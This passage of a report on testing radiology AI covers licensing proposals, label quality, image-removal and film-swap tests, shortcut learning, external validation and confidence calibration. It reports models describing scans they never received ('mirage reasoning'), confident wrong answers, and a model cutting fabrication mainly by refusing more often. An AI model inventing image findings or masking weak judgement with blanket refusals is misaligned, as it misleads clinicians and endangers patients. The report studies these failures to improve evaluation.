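This counts against the hope that stages will add to benchmark scores, because the standardised test was the better guide for these doctors. The finding may not apply to software, though, because a model may have trained on similar or identical questions, whereas a doctor can hardly pass the exam without learning a great deal that is useful on the ward. The Milestones' weakness also comes partly from the raters. The shortcut, handover and whole-case tests depend less on a supervisor's impression because they count right and wrong answers.

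### Trusting someone with a task

Entrustable professional activities are tasks that a supervisor may trust a trainee to do unsupervised. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) dates the idea to 2005. The supervisor decides how much supervision is needed for one task at a time, which suits software with uneven skills. A hospital might trust a program to move adults' films with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the queue, if they come from two named scanners, while a radiologist still reads every film. But these decisions depend on supervisors' judgement, so they are open to some of the same errors as the Milestones.

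Olle ten Cate and his colleagues also extended the idea to software in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). They were writing about tools for medical education, such as programs that screen medical school applications, not programs that read scans. They propose judging a tool by its ability, integrity and benevolence, as supervisors judge a trainee. Ability can be tested, but benevolence raises the same problem as the commitment column, unless it means only that the tool's behaviour serves the people it affects.

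### Licensing software like a doctor

Since 2025, several groups have proposed certifying medical AI much as hospitals and state boards certify doctors. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol called for a clinical certification pathway, first in the *Lancet* and then in a *Radiology* editorial. Rajpurkar told the Radiological Society of North America that certification requires an understanding of clinical work that goes beyond the FDA's usual role, and that independent bodies might do it. He expects the debate to change once AI can competently handle the range of tasks a senior resident does.

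*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, with Ateev Mehrotra, November 2025) works out the comparison in the most detail. In the version summarised by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a generative AI system would first pass the equivalent of national board exams, then go through a supervised pilot, called an AI "residency", at an accredited centre. Its licence would specify which functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow. The system would retake updated benchmarks every year, and a board could put it on probation or revoke its licence.

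According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, the developer would get the licence for its base model. That could be a weak point, because networks with the same base can still diverge, as D'Amour's retinal networks did. A licence for a base model is therefore little evidence of how a product will perform after someone else has trained it further, and the local checks would have to catch the difference.

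In an editorial on the proposal, Rittenberg (2025) and two colleagues argued that existing rules can adequately cover many single-purpose programs. That would keep most radiology classifiers under those rules and reserve licences for general models. The division makes sense for the whole-case test, which an image-only classifier can't take, but single-purpose programs still need the shortcut and handover tests.

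Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026, for AI that works without constant supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exam. Human clinicians would then review its work on a set number of patients. The licence would last one or two years and cover a defined range of work. The system would hand over anything serious or outside that range. Congress would have to create a new federal office to run the scheme.

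An exam pass at the human median is another benchmark score, with the same weaknesses as other benchmark scores for software. The supervised period is more promising, because reviewers could see how the system handles real histories and unfamiliar patients. But a set number of patients would not be enough to test it on rare findings. At the rate in the Thai collection, 10,000 consecutive films would contain about five cases of pneumothorax. A "residency" for radiology software would need rare cases with known diagnoses, deliberately added to the ordinary work.

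## Testing whether the score comes from the disease in the image

An assessor who tests software on cases with known diagnoses has to decide whose diagnoses to trust. The assessor can then remove the images to see how much the score drops, check whether the system relies on image features other than the disease, and repeat the test at another hospital. These checks are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and a system that fails an early one may not need the later ones.

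### Whose diagnosis counts as correct?

The reference standard for a radiology test can be a biopsy, a later CT scan, a year or more of follow-up, a panel's vote, one radiologist's opinion or labels a program extracted from old reports. A biopsy is the most reliable for the tissue it samples. But doctors only biopsy patients when they already suspect disease, so a test set made from biopsies leaves out the cancers that everyone missed. Long follow-up finds some of those, but a panel's vote still leaves out any cancer that all its members overlooked.

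Mistakes in the reference standard can make a worse system score higher than a better one. Suppose the labels are wrong for 80 of 1,000 test films. A system that diagnosed every patient correctly would score 92%, while one that had learned the labellers' habits, mistakes included, could score 97%.

The best account of how hospitals run into this problem is a field study, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021). "Ground truth" is the machine-learning term for a reference standard. The study followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months of 2019. The managers, all radiologists or other medically trained staff, were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. The tools estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, outlined brain tumours, moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, and looked for cancer on mammograms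 and on breast ultrasound.

The developers reported excellent scores, including an AUC of 0.989 for the bone age tool and 0.93 for the mammogram tool. None of the five tools met the managers' expectations when they tried them on the hospital's own cases. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool's outline included half the scalp.

To find an explanation, the managers compared how people had labelled the images with how they themselves worked. The experts who labelled images for the mammogram tool had deliberately not looked at the patients' earlier images, so that they would have the same information as the software. One manager called this "not even close to real practice", and the department would have treated it as malpractice. The ultrasound software was given two cropped images and no patient history.

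Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the labels recorded the experts' "know-what", the conclusions they stated, but left out their "know-how". Know-how is the set of practices that get a radiologist to an acceptable level of certainty, such as comparing films and weighing other evidence about the patient. The distinction draws on Polanyi and fits the Dreyfus model well. Two radiologists can write "probably benign" on the same film, one because she recognised the pattern and the other because he applied a rule. Their labels are identical, so neither training on them nor scoring against them can distinguish the two kinds of reader.

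The study is much weaker evidence that the five tools were bad. It covers one hospital, and for the breast tools the hospital's reference standard was worse than the developers'. The developers had used biopsies for the mammogram tool and biopsies or one-year follow-up for the ultrasound tool, while the hospital mostly relied on one radiologist's judgement. When the software and the radiologist disagreed, nobody could be sure which was wrong, and a manager said there were many cases of each. The hospital hesitated over these two tools but went further with the other three, whose developers had scored them only against expert opinion. With the chest tool, the managers accepted some false alarms because a radiologist would still read every film.

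The managers also decided to count enlarged hearts as normal in the chest pilot, because they didn't want those films at the top of the queue. This choice could change the tool's score without changing any of its answers.

In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, a later article for managers, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) recommend examining the ground truth behind performance reports. For a radiology product, an assessor should ask who or what supplied the correct answers, what information they had, and how often two labellers disagreed. If two qualified radiologists agree on only 85% of films, a score of 95% against one of them mostly shows that the software has learned that radiologist's opinions.

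### Taking the image away

An assessor can test a general model by asking it about an image without supplying the image. A model that depends on the image should then do no better than guessing, or say that it can't answer.

Researchers published a large experiment of this kind in March 2026, using leading late-2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They first asked the models 200 questions about images they never supplied, and the models often answered as if they had seen them. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a standard-format report describing clear lungs and a normal-sized heart. Asked about an MRI scan, Gemini 3 Pro described a large bright area in the left half of the brain and diagnosed a stroke. Asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

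The researchers call this "mirage reasoning". They also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing image, including a chest X-ray, 200 times for each kind, and its answers leaned towards serious disease. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence made nearly all of them invent images more often. This matters in a hospital even if the model reads real films well, because an upload can fail and the model might then report on a film it never received.

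They then ran standard benchmarks with and without the images. One was MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions with five possible answers each, so random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |

The researchers conclude that, for every model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. That holds for the first two models in the table but not for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the three, which depended on the images most and gained 39.9 points from them.

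Answering without the image isn't always a fault, because a question that gives a patient's age and symptoms can narrow down the diagnosis, and a good doctor would use that information too. But points earned this way are not evidence that the model can read a scan.

GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. An assessor who announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how much of the score comes from the text.

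To correct for this, the researchers discarded every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image. Only 514 of the 2,000 questions were left, and the models' accuracy on them fell to between 39% and 52%. These results overstate the problem, because the method also discards questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed independently among five answers, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

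### A chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four American health systems. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared eight models with three human readers on 200 randomly chosen cases. MedGemma scored 83.84% and the best human reader scored 77.27%. The paper described this as the first time that AI had consistently surpassed expert human evaluation of chest X-rays.

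The human experts were radiology residents, who are still in training. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 198 questions, of which MedGemma got 166 right and the best resident got 153. Part of that 13-question gap could be luck.

The mirage researchers then trained a language model that cannot process images on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public questions and answers, leaving out the X-rays. The model had three billion weights, which is small by current standards. On test questions it had not seen, it scored higher than both the frontier models that received the X-rays and the human readers.

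A model that never sees a film can do this only if the questions give away their answers. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the radiologists' reports, without the images. Pal and colleagues chose this method so that GPT-4o could not invent findings from an image it had misread. Radiologists reviewed samples of the questions, and in a check of 200 they found only one that did not match its film. This shows that the answers are correct, but not that anyone needs the film to find them. All eight models in the comparison received images, so there was no text-only model to reveal the problem.

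Hundreds of thousands of questions written by the same procedure will probably share patterns in the wording of right and wrong options. Holding back some questions for the test does not help, because they have the same patterns as the training questions. The original results hint at this. More than a third of the questions were about absent findings, and some general models did far better on these than on questions about present findings. Eagle2 scored 86% on absent findings and 54% on present ones, and Phi-3.5 scored 80% and 36%. Any given rare disease is absent from most films, so a model could do well on questions about absent findings by picking whichever finding is usually absent.

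A high score on ReXVQA is not enough to establish that a model reads films better than residents do, because the residents had not practised on 100,000 questions in the same style. MedGemma may still have used the films.

*Mirage Probes*, a later paper, compared the internal activity of two open models on questions that did and did not produce mirages. The models sometimes answered from patterns in the text, and at other times seemed to build a false image internally and answer as if it were real. Rewriting the questions could fix the first fault but not the second.

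Smaller models seem to depend on text to very different degrees. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that accuracy on a four-option medical benchmark fell by 6.9 to 19.6 points without the images. Two models fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Another, Qwen3-VL-4B, dropped from 53.9% to 36.5%, so it kept about 40% of its advantage over guessing.

### Swapping one patient's film for another's

A model may behave differently when the image is removed, so *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes several substitutes for the image, including a blank picture, a film with its pixels shuffled, and a similar film chosen to mislead. A model counts as visually reliant if its answer changes when the image is missing or uninformative.

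A natural next step is to give the model another patient's film, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. Two patients may both have clear lungs, and a model that looked carefully at both films would then give the same answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a model trained on medical images by reinforcement learning changed only 39.8% of its answers when researchers shuffled the images between questions, compared with 48.2% before that training. This result doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the model ignored the image entirely in the other 60.2% of its answers.

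Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) avoid this mistake in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by controlling what the new film shows. They asked eight open-weight systems yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film shows a given finding. They kept each question but replaced the film, once with another patient's film that had the same correct answer and once with a film that had the opposite one. A perfect reader would keep every correct answer after the first swap and change every one after the second.

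| System | Correct answers kept (same-answer film) | Correct answers changed (opposite-answer film) | Balanced accuracy where the film is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
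| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 100% | 0% | 53.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed about as many answers when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. The first four systems used the image, but when the new film reversed the correct answer, they still repeated about half of the answers they had gotten right.

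Most of this did not show up in ordinary accuracy. One block of 452 questions asked only about findings that were present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. The text-only model scored 91.8% on this block, ahead of Gemma-4-26B, which had the films.

In the study's comparison with human readers, two board-certified radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. MedGemma had beaten the residents on ReXVQA, but in this study a newer version only modestly outperformed its text-only relative. The two tests used different kinds of questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who had seen only the ReXVQA score would have been badly surprised by these results.

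The swap test can't distinguish between a model that ignored the new film and one that misread it, because either can leave the answer unchanged. Some of the labels, which come from radiologists' reports, will also be wrong. The study covers open-weight models, so it provides little evidence about the strongest commercial ones.

### Shortcuts inside the image

A system can depend heavily on the image without using the signs of disease in it. The textbook example, the tank story, is probably a legend, but three studies document the same failure in radiology.

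In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two places, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. A network could also identify which institution a film came from more than 99.9% of the time. About 34% of the Mount Sinai films had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH films, so ranking the films only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

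A chest drain is a less clear case than a cue that has nothing to do with the lungs, because it is evidence that the patient has, or recently had, a collapsed lung. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, and colleagues (2020) sorted the films of collapsed lungs in a public test set by whether they showed a drain. A network with an overall AUC of 0.87 reached 0.94 on the films with drains and 0.77 on those without. Most of the patients without drains had not been treated yet, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed it.

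Developers built many Covid-19 classifiers in a hurry during the pandemic. They often took films of infected patients from one source and films of everyone else from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) trained networks on such data and got AUCs above 0.99 on held-back films from the same sources. On films from elsewhere, the AUCs fell to roughly 0.70 to 0.76. To find out why, they used other networks to alter films until the classifier put them in the opposite class. Some changes were in the lungs, but others were in text markers at the edge of the film and in the position of the shoulders.

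Newer general models receive a question as well as a film, so they can find shortcuts in either. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* points out that a model trained on chest X-ray questions can learn that certain phrasings usually go with "yes". Editing the film will not expose this shortcut, so a general model needs both the swap test and a search for cues in the image.

To test whether the models' answers depended on the disease, Lotfinia and colleagues used 452 films on which radiologists had drawn a box around it. Among the three general models that used the image, blacking out the box changed 34% of correct answers for MedGemma, 30% for Gemma and 18% for Qwen. Blacking out a box of the same size in a far corner changed between 3% and 10%. So the models responded to the disease, but most of their correct answers stayed the same without the marked region.

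The surviving answers are doubtful evidence of shortcuts, because the RAD-DINO classifier was the best system in the swap test and blacking out the box changed only 6% of its correct answers. Some diseases leave signs outside the box, such as fluid elsewhere in the lungs. On films of enlarged hearts, a black rectangle fitted around the heart may itself show how wide the heart is. Evans and colleagues found that breast radiologists can do better than chance on patches of tissue that contain no visible cancer, so evidence outside the marked region is not always a shortcut. To identify a shortcut, the assessor has to name a particular cue, such as the drain, and test it separately.

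The same problem affects tests that ask a model to point at the disease. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) scored boxes drawn by models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MedGemma on their overlap with the correct box, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The models averaged 0.05 to 0.24, while always drawing a box in the middle of the image would have scored 0.10. Cropping the image to the correct region made every model less accurate on closed questions, by 0.9 to 18 points.

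The loss from cropping suggests that the models use the rest of the image, as experienced radiologists do. But radiologists who can't locate a cancer after half a second can usually point to it when they have more time. These models couldn't, even with no time limit. At best, they have something like the radiologist's first impression without the search that follows.

Small findings seem to be a particular weakness. Researchers at Kobe University tested six vision-language models, without any special training, on 247 chest images. According to AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*, the models found between less than 1% and 27% of lung nodules. Some had excellent specificity, but a model that hardly ever reports a nodule will have high specificity whether or not it can recognize one.

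Conditions on the ward may also change what a system relies on. In a standing chest film, the X-rays usually pass from back to front, while in a portable bedside film they pass from front to back. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test, blacking out the disease changed 72% of Gemma's correct answers on back-to-front films but only 21% on front-to-back ones. Gemma may have relied more on other cues in the bedside films, which come from sicker patients. But the two groups of films also had different mixes of diseases, and the 72% is based on only 61 correct answers, so the gap needs checking before anyone attributes it to a shortcut.

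### Another hospital, another scanner, other patients

External validation means testing a system on patients, hospitals or scanners not used in its training. It is the usual way to catch shortcuts that nobody thought to look for, because many shortcuts are specific to one site. It exposed shortcuts in both Zech's and DeGrave's networks. TranSpread's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026) reports that the evidence for the newest general models still comes largely from public benchmarks and old patient records.

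A system's score can drop at the new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts, and each needs its own check.

| Possible cause of the drop | How to check |
|---|---|
| A shortcut is missing or means something else | Compare films with and without the suspected cue |
| The scores have shifted past a fixed threshold | See whether specificity rose as sensitivity fell, then reset the threshold on local films |
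| The new patients have subtler disease | Have radiologists read films from both hospitals |
| The hospitals use different reference standards | Have the same people relabel a sample from each |
| The test was small | Work out the margin of error |

The managers Lebovitz studied faced several of these problems at once. The bone age tool had been tested only where its developers worked, so the managers were right to try it locally. When it did badly, one of them asked whether the hospital's standards differed from the developers'. If so, the tool could have done badly without reading the hand films any differently than before.

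Human experts also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. The radiologists in Tübingen were clearly worse at judging upside-down chest films, but nobody would conclude that they had been relying on shortcuts. Rousse and Dreyfus expect experts to fall back to a lower stage temporarily when their equipment changes, and a radiologist who moves to a hospital with different scanners may need some weeks to adjust.

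A fair test therefore compares the system's drop in sensitivity between hospitals with the drop for radiologists who read the same films. Suppose the system's sensitivity falls from 90% at the developer's hospital to 80% at the buyer's. If the radiologists fall from 88% to 79%, the buyer's films are probably harder. If they fall only to 87%, something about the new setting affects the software in particular. The assessor should choose radiologists who are new to both hospitals, since the buyer's own staff have already adapted to its scanners.

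Even when the radiologist's and the product's scores drop equally at the new hospital, the radiologist is likely to improve with practice there. A product with fixed weights will not improve unless the vendor retrains it or someone resets its threshold.

Buyers tend to overestimate what external validation proves, because a model can pass it by using a shortcut that also works at the new hospitals. Doctors in most hospitals treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a network that detects drains instead of the collapse could keep its overall score at a dozen new sites and still miss untreated patients at each one.

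Lotfinia and colleagues ran their swap test on films from Boston, then repeated it on films from Stanford. Every system fell into the same category as before, and the ranking by balanced accuracy hardly changed. LLaVA-Med had a balanced accuracy of 50% in Boston, and a system that answers "yes" to everything will get 50% at any hospital. A new scanner doesn't affect the score of a model that never uses the film, so an assessor should do the image checks before drawing conclusions from a stable score.

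The test images should come from as wide a variety of patients as of hospitals. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) warns that average scores can hide differences between groups of patients.

Small differences between groups should not cause alarm until a second test confirms them. In the Boston films, blacking out the disease changed more of Gemma's correct answers for women (37%) than for men (25%), and swapping the film affected its answers less in older patients than in younger ones. In the Stanford films, the swap test showed no statistically significant difference by sex or age, but the difference between standing and bedside films appeared again for both Gemma and the RAD-DINO classifier. An assessor with a limited number of films should therefore include enough bedside films.

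## Testing unfamiliar cases and the recognition of limits

A system can respond to the disease in the image and still lack the competence to judge a case unlike those in its training data. In the Dreyfus model, discomfort alerts an expert to an unfamiliar case. Nobody can observe this discomfort in a machine, but an assessor can give the machine hard and rare cases and check whether longer reasoning helps, whether its stated confidence falls, and whether it declines to answer when the rules allow it.

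The main public test of this kind is Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Its first version, from September 2025, measured only accuracy on hard cases. The 2026 version also collects confidence ratings and allows "I don't know" as an answer.

### Fifty hard cases

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) built the first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* from difficult cases collected from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Both had to have seen a similar case in the previous five years, and the image alone had to be enough for one unambiguous diagnosis. The team has kept the cases private so that developers can't train on them.

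Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each gave one diagnosis per case. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point. Each model ran three times in its reasoning mode, through its ordinary web interface.

| Reader | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
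| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The radiologists' lead is far too large to be luck. The trainees' overall score of 45% is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by type of scan gives them 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. No weighted average of these scores can be 45%, and weighting them by number of cases gives 56%. GPT-5's breakdown does match its total. If 56% is right, the models of 2025 were even further behind the trainees than the reported score suggests.

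Scores also depend on the question format. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) used 106 multiple-choice questions drawn from Radiopaedia, a public website of radiology cases. Expert neuroradiologists got 91.5% right, compared with about 68% for GPT-5 and 70% for Gemini 2.5. GPT-5's score was more than twice what it got when it had to name the diagnosis itself. Multiple-choice options let a model eliminate wrong answers, and developers may have trained their models on the site's public cases. Datta and colleagues mention a study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on the Case of the Day quiz of the Radiological Society of North America, not significantly different from expert radiologists. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a comparison on the same quiz with only two human readers, both senior radiologists.

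If a model's written reasoning works as deliberation does for an expert, it should help most on hard cases. Datta and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The average time per case rose from 10 to 66 seconds, while accuracy rose from 25% to 26%, a gain of half a case. This is some evidence that GPT-5's errors came from what it had extracted from the image, which more reasoning could not fix.

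The first version's instructions told the models to leave out any "uncertainty statements", so a model with no good answer had to guess. The results show how far the models' skill reached, but they don't show whether the models could have identified the cases beyond it.

### Errors in the written reasoning

Datta and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and sorted the faults into a taxonomy they adapted from research on radiologists' mistakes. Their examples come from GPT-5.

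| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Under-detection | It missed the ballooned end of a ureter bulging into the bladder |
| Over-detection | In the same case, it reported cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Mislocalisation | It found a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the heart's right atrium |
| Misinterpretation | It noted a raised collarbone, then diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of a dislocation at the end of the collarbone |
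| Premature closure | It settled on the wrong brain disease from one sign and added that the case needed no further explanation |
| Findings that contradict the summary | It described signs of overinflated lungs, then called the film normal |

They also list four biases that can cause such errors: anchoring on an early idea, favouring diagnoses that are common in the training data, neglecting part of the image, and being swayed by the wording of the question. The anchoring example comes closest to the Dreyfus model. GPT-5 first suggested that both of a child's hips were displaced. Partway through, it described features of the correct diagnosis, a thigh bone that had not formed properly, but then returned to its first idea. Rousse and Dreyfus describe competent performers who stick to a chosen plan after it has stopped fitting, and experts who gain a new perspective from this kind of detail.

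Humans anchor too, however, and the paper has no counts of how often the models or the radiologists made each error, so it can't show that anchoring distinguishes the models from the radiologists. The models' written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer. One of the examples arguably reflects a flaw in the test. GPT-5 identified both abnormal fusions between bones in a foot but reported only one, probably because the instructions required a single diagnosis.

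### Gemini 3.0 Pro and the trainees

Two months later, a new model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, performed very differently on the same 50 cases. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported that it scored 51% through Google's web tool and averaged 57% over three further runs with its longest reasoning setting (59%, 52% and 60%).

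One case Gemini solved was an acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had missed. GPT-5 had alternated between two other bowel conditions, both wrong. Gemini located the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed fat around it, and ruled out five similar conditions before answering.

The jump from 30% to over 50% in one generation is large. The claim that Gemini passed the trainees is less secure, because it relies on the doubtful 45%. If the trainees scored 56%, a score of 51% would put Gemini slightly behind them, and 57% would put it about level. Either way, four trainees and 50 cases are too few to settle a difference of three cases.

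### Permission to say "I don't know"

The lab tested 16 models on the 200 cases in RadLE 2.0. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earns the full 10 points, a wrong one with high confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000 points.

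Suppose two readers each get 120 of the 200 cases right, with full confidence every time. The first is also fully confident on the 80 it gets wrong, and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400 points. The second answers "I don't know" on 50 of the remaining 80 and is fully confident but wrong on the other 30, so it scores 1,200 − 300 = 900. Both have a raw accuracy of 60%.

The rule has a quirk. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it with full confidence is worth on average

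10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points,

which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. If the lower ratings win and lose proportionally less, a system that wants the most points should claim full confidence at 55% just as it would at 99%. The rule therefore rewards telling probable hits from probable misses, and nothing finer. A hospital might well want a stricter limit than even odds, since a confident wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a right one does good.

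The radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model 758. Different models led on the three measures.

| Measure | What raises it | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct diagnoses across all 200 cases | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
| Confidence-weighted score | Correct answers with high confidence, and few confident errors | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| Handover readiness | Reliable answers, many cases answered alone, and uncertain cases passed to a human | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) |

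Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists in raw accuracy, but no model scored above 77% of their confidence-weighted score. The Decoder reports that the researchers attribute this to several models guessing when they would have done better to decline. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine were the worst at this, attempting nearly every case and often giving wrong answers, usually with high confidence.

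The near-tie on accuracy needs careful interpretation because Gemini 3.0 Pro was 26 to 32 points behind the radiologists on the first version and did not obviously improve in between. The new cases may have been harder for humans, or the new panel weaker. The option to decline could also have narrowed the gap. If "I don't know" counts as a miss, declining can lower a radiologist's score but doesn't affect a model that always guesses. A radiologist who declines 40 cases, 15 of which a guess would have got right, would lose 7.5 points of accuracy.

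A good handover score also does not prove that a model recognises unfamiliar cases. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved the rate at which Muse Spark 1.1 made things up, largely because the model refuses more often. Grok 4.5 made up more than its predecessor, even though it also got more right. A developer can thus make a model refuse more often without making it better at judging when to refuse. The handover measure guards against this partly by counting how many cases a model answers alone. But because it merges three quantities into one number, a hospital should ask for them separately. A system that answers 150 of 200 cases and gets 15 wrong may suit a night shift with no radiologist to spare, while one that answers 80 and gets 2 wrong would suit almost any other setting.

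These models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. The lab plans to add new models as they appear, but by early December 2026 it did not seem to have published scores for the stronger models. The 231-point gap may already be smaller.

### Calibration

A confidence rating is useful only if more confident answers are more often correct. In a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, testers group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The result is the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

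Suppose a system reads 100 films. It states 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 35 right (70%). It states 60% on the other 50 and gets 30 right (60%). Its calibration error is

0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10.

The vendor can remove the calibration error without changing the network by displaying "70%" wherever the system states 90%, but this leaves the system hardly more useful. If it hands over the 50 films on which it is less confident, it passes on 20 of its 35 errors and still makes the other 15.

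A second system with the same overall accuracy is right on 45 of the 50 films where it states 90% confidence and on 20 of the 50 where it states 40%. Its calibration error is also zero, but handing over the less certain half removes 30 of the 35 errors. This system is better at discrimination, which means giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The AUC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.55 for the first system and 0.77 for the second. A handover depends mainly on discrimination, so an assessor who asks only for the calibration error can miss the more important number.

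Current open models do poorly on unfamiliar cases and at recognizing their limits. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models on three sets of questions about medical images, mostly radiology. They asked each question 20 times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 65% of the time, with an average confidence of 95%.

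Larger models were more accurate in some families but no better calibrated. Qwen's smallest version, with 2 billion weights, and its 32-billion-weight version both had a calibration gap of 30 points. Asking the models to reason step by step hardly helped either. *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, 2026), a short summary by a physician, makes the stronger claim that greater scale raises average accuracy but also the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. The results of Byun and colleagues support only the weaker claim that scale doesn't fix overconfidence.

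A simple correction, fitted on answers the researchers already had, worked far better than any prompt. When the models stated their confidence in words, it cut the calibration error on open-ended questions from 0.42 to 0.04. It did not change discrimination, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether the model's answer depended on the image, which they obtained by distorting the image and comparing the outputs. This raised the AUC by about 5 points on average and 7 on open-ended questions. Checks of whether a benchmark score depends on the image can therefore also help to flag individual answers that don't.

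### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can also change the confidence that a model states. For this, developers need a scoring rule that rewards honesty at every level, which the RadLE rule probably does not. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

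*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*².

The average penalty's slope with respect to the stated confidence *c* is 2*c* − 2*p*, so the penalty is smallest when *c* equals the accuracy *p*. At 70% accuracy, the average penalty is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 70% and 0.30 for a stated confidence of 100%.

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, used this rule to train two small open models. They made four versions of each question, with either the image or a black rectangle and either the original or altered answer options, and had the model answer each version ten times. The share of right answers became the target for its confidence. They added a penalty for when removing the image lowered accuracy without a matching drop in confidence. The table gives results for MedGemma on three collections that mix radiology with other medical images. Only the first supplied training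 questions.

| Test set | Accuracy before training | Calibration error, before and after | AUC of confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (familiar) | 70.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
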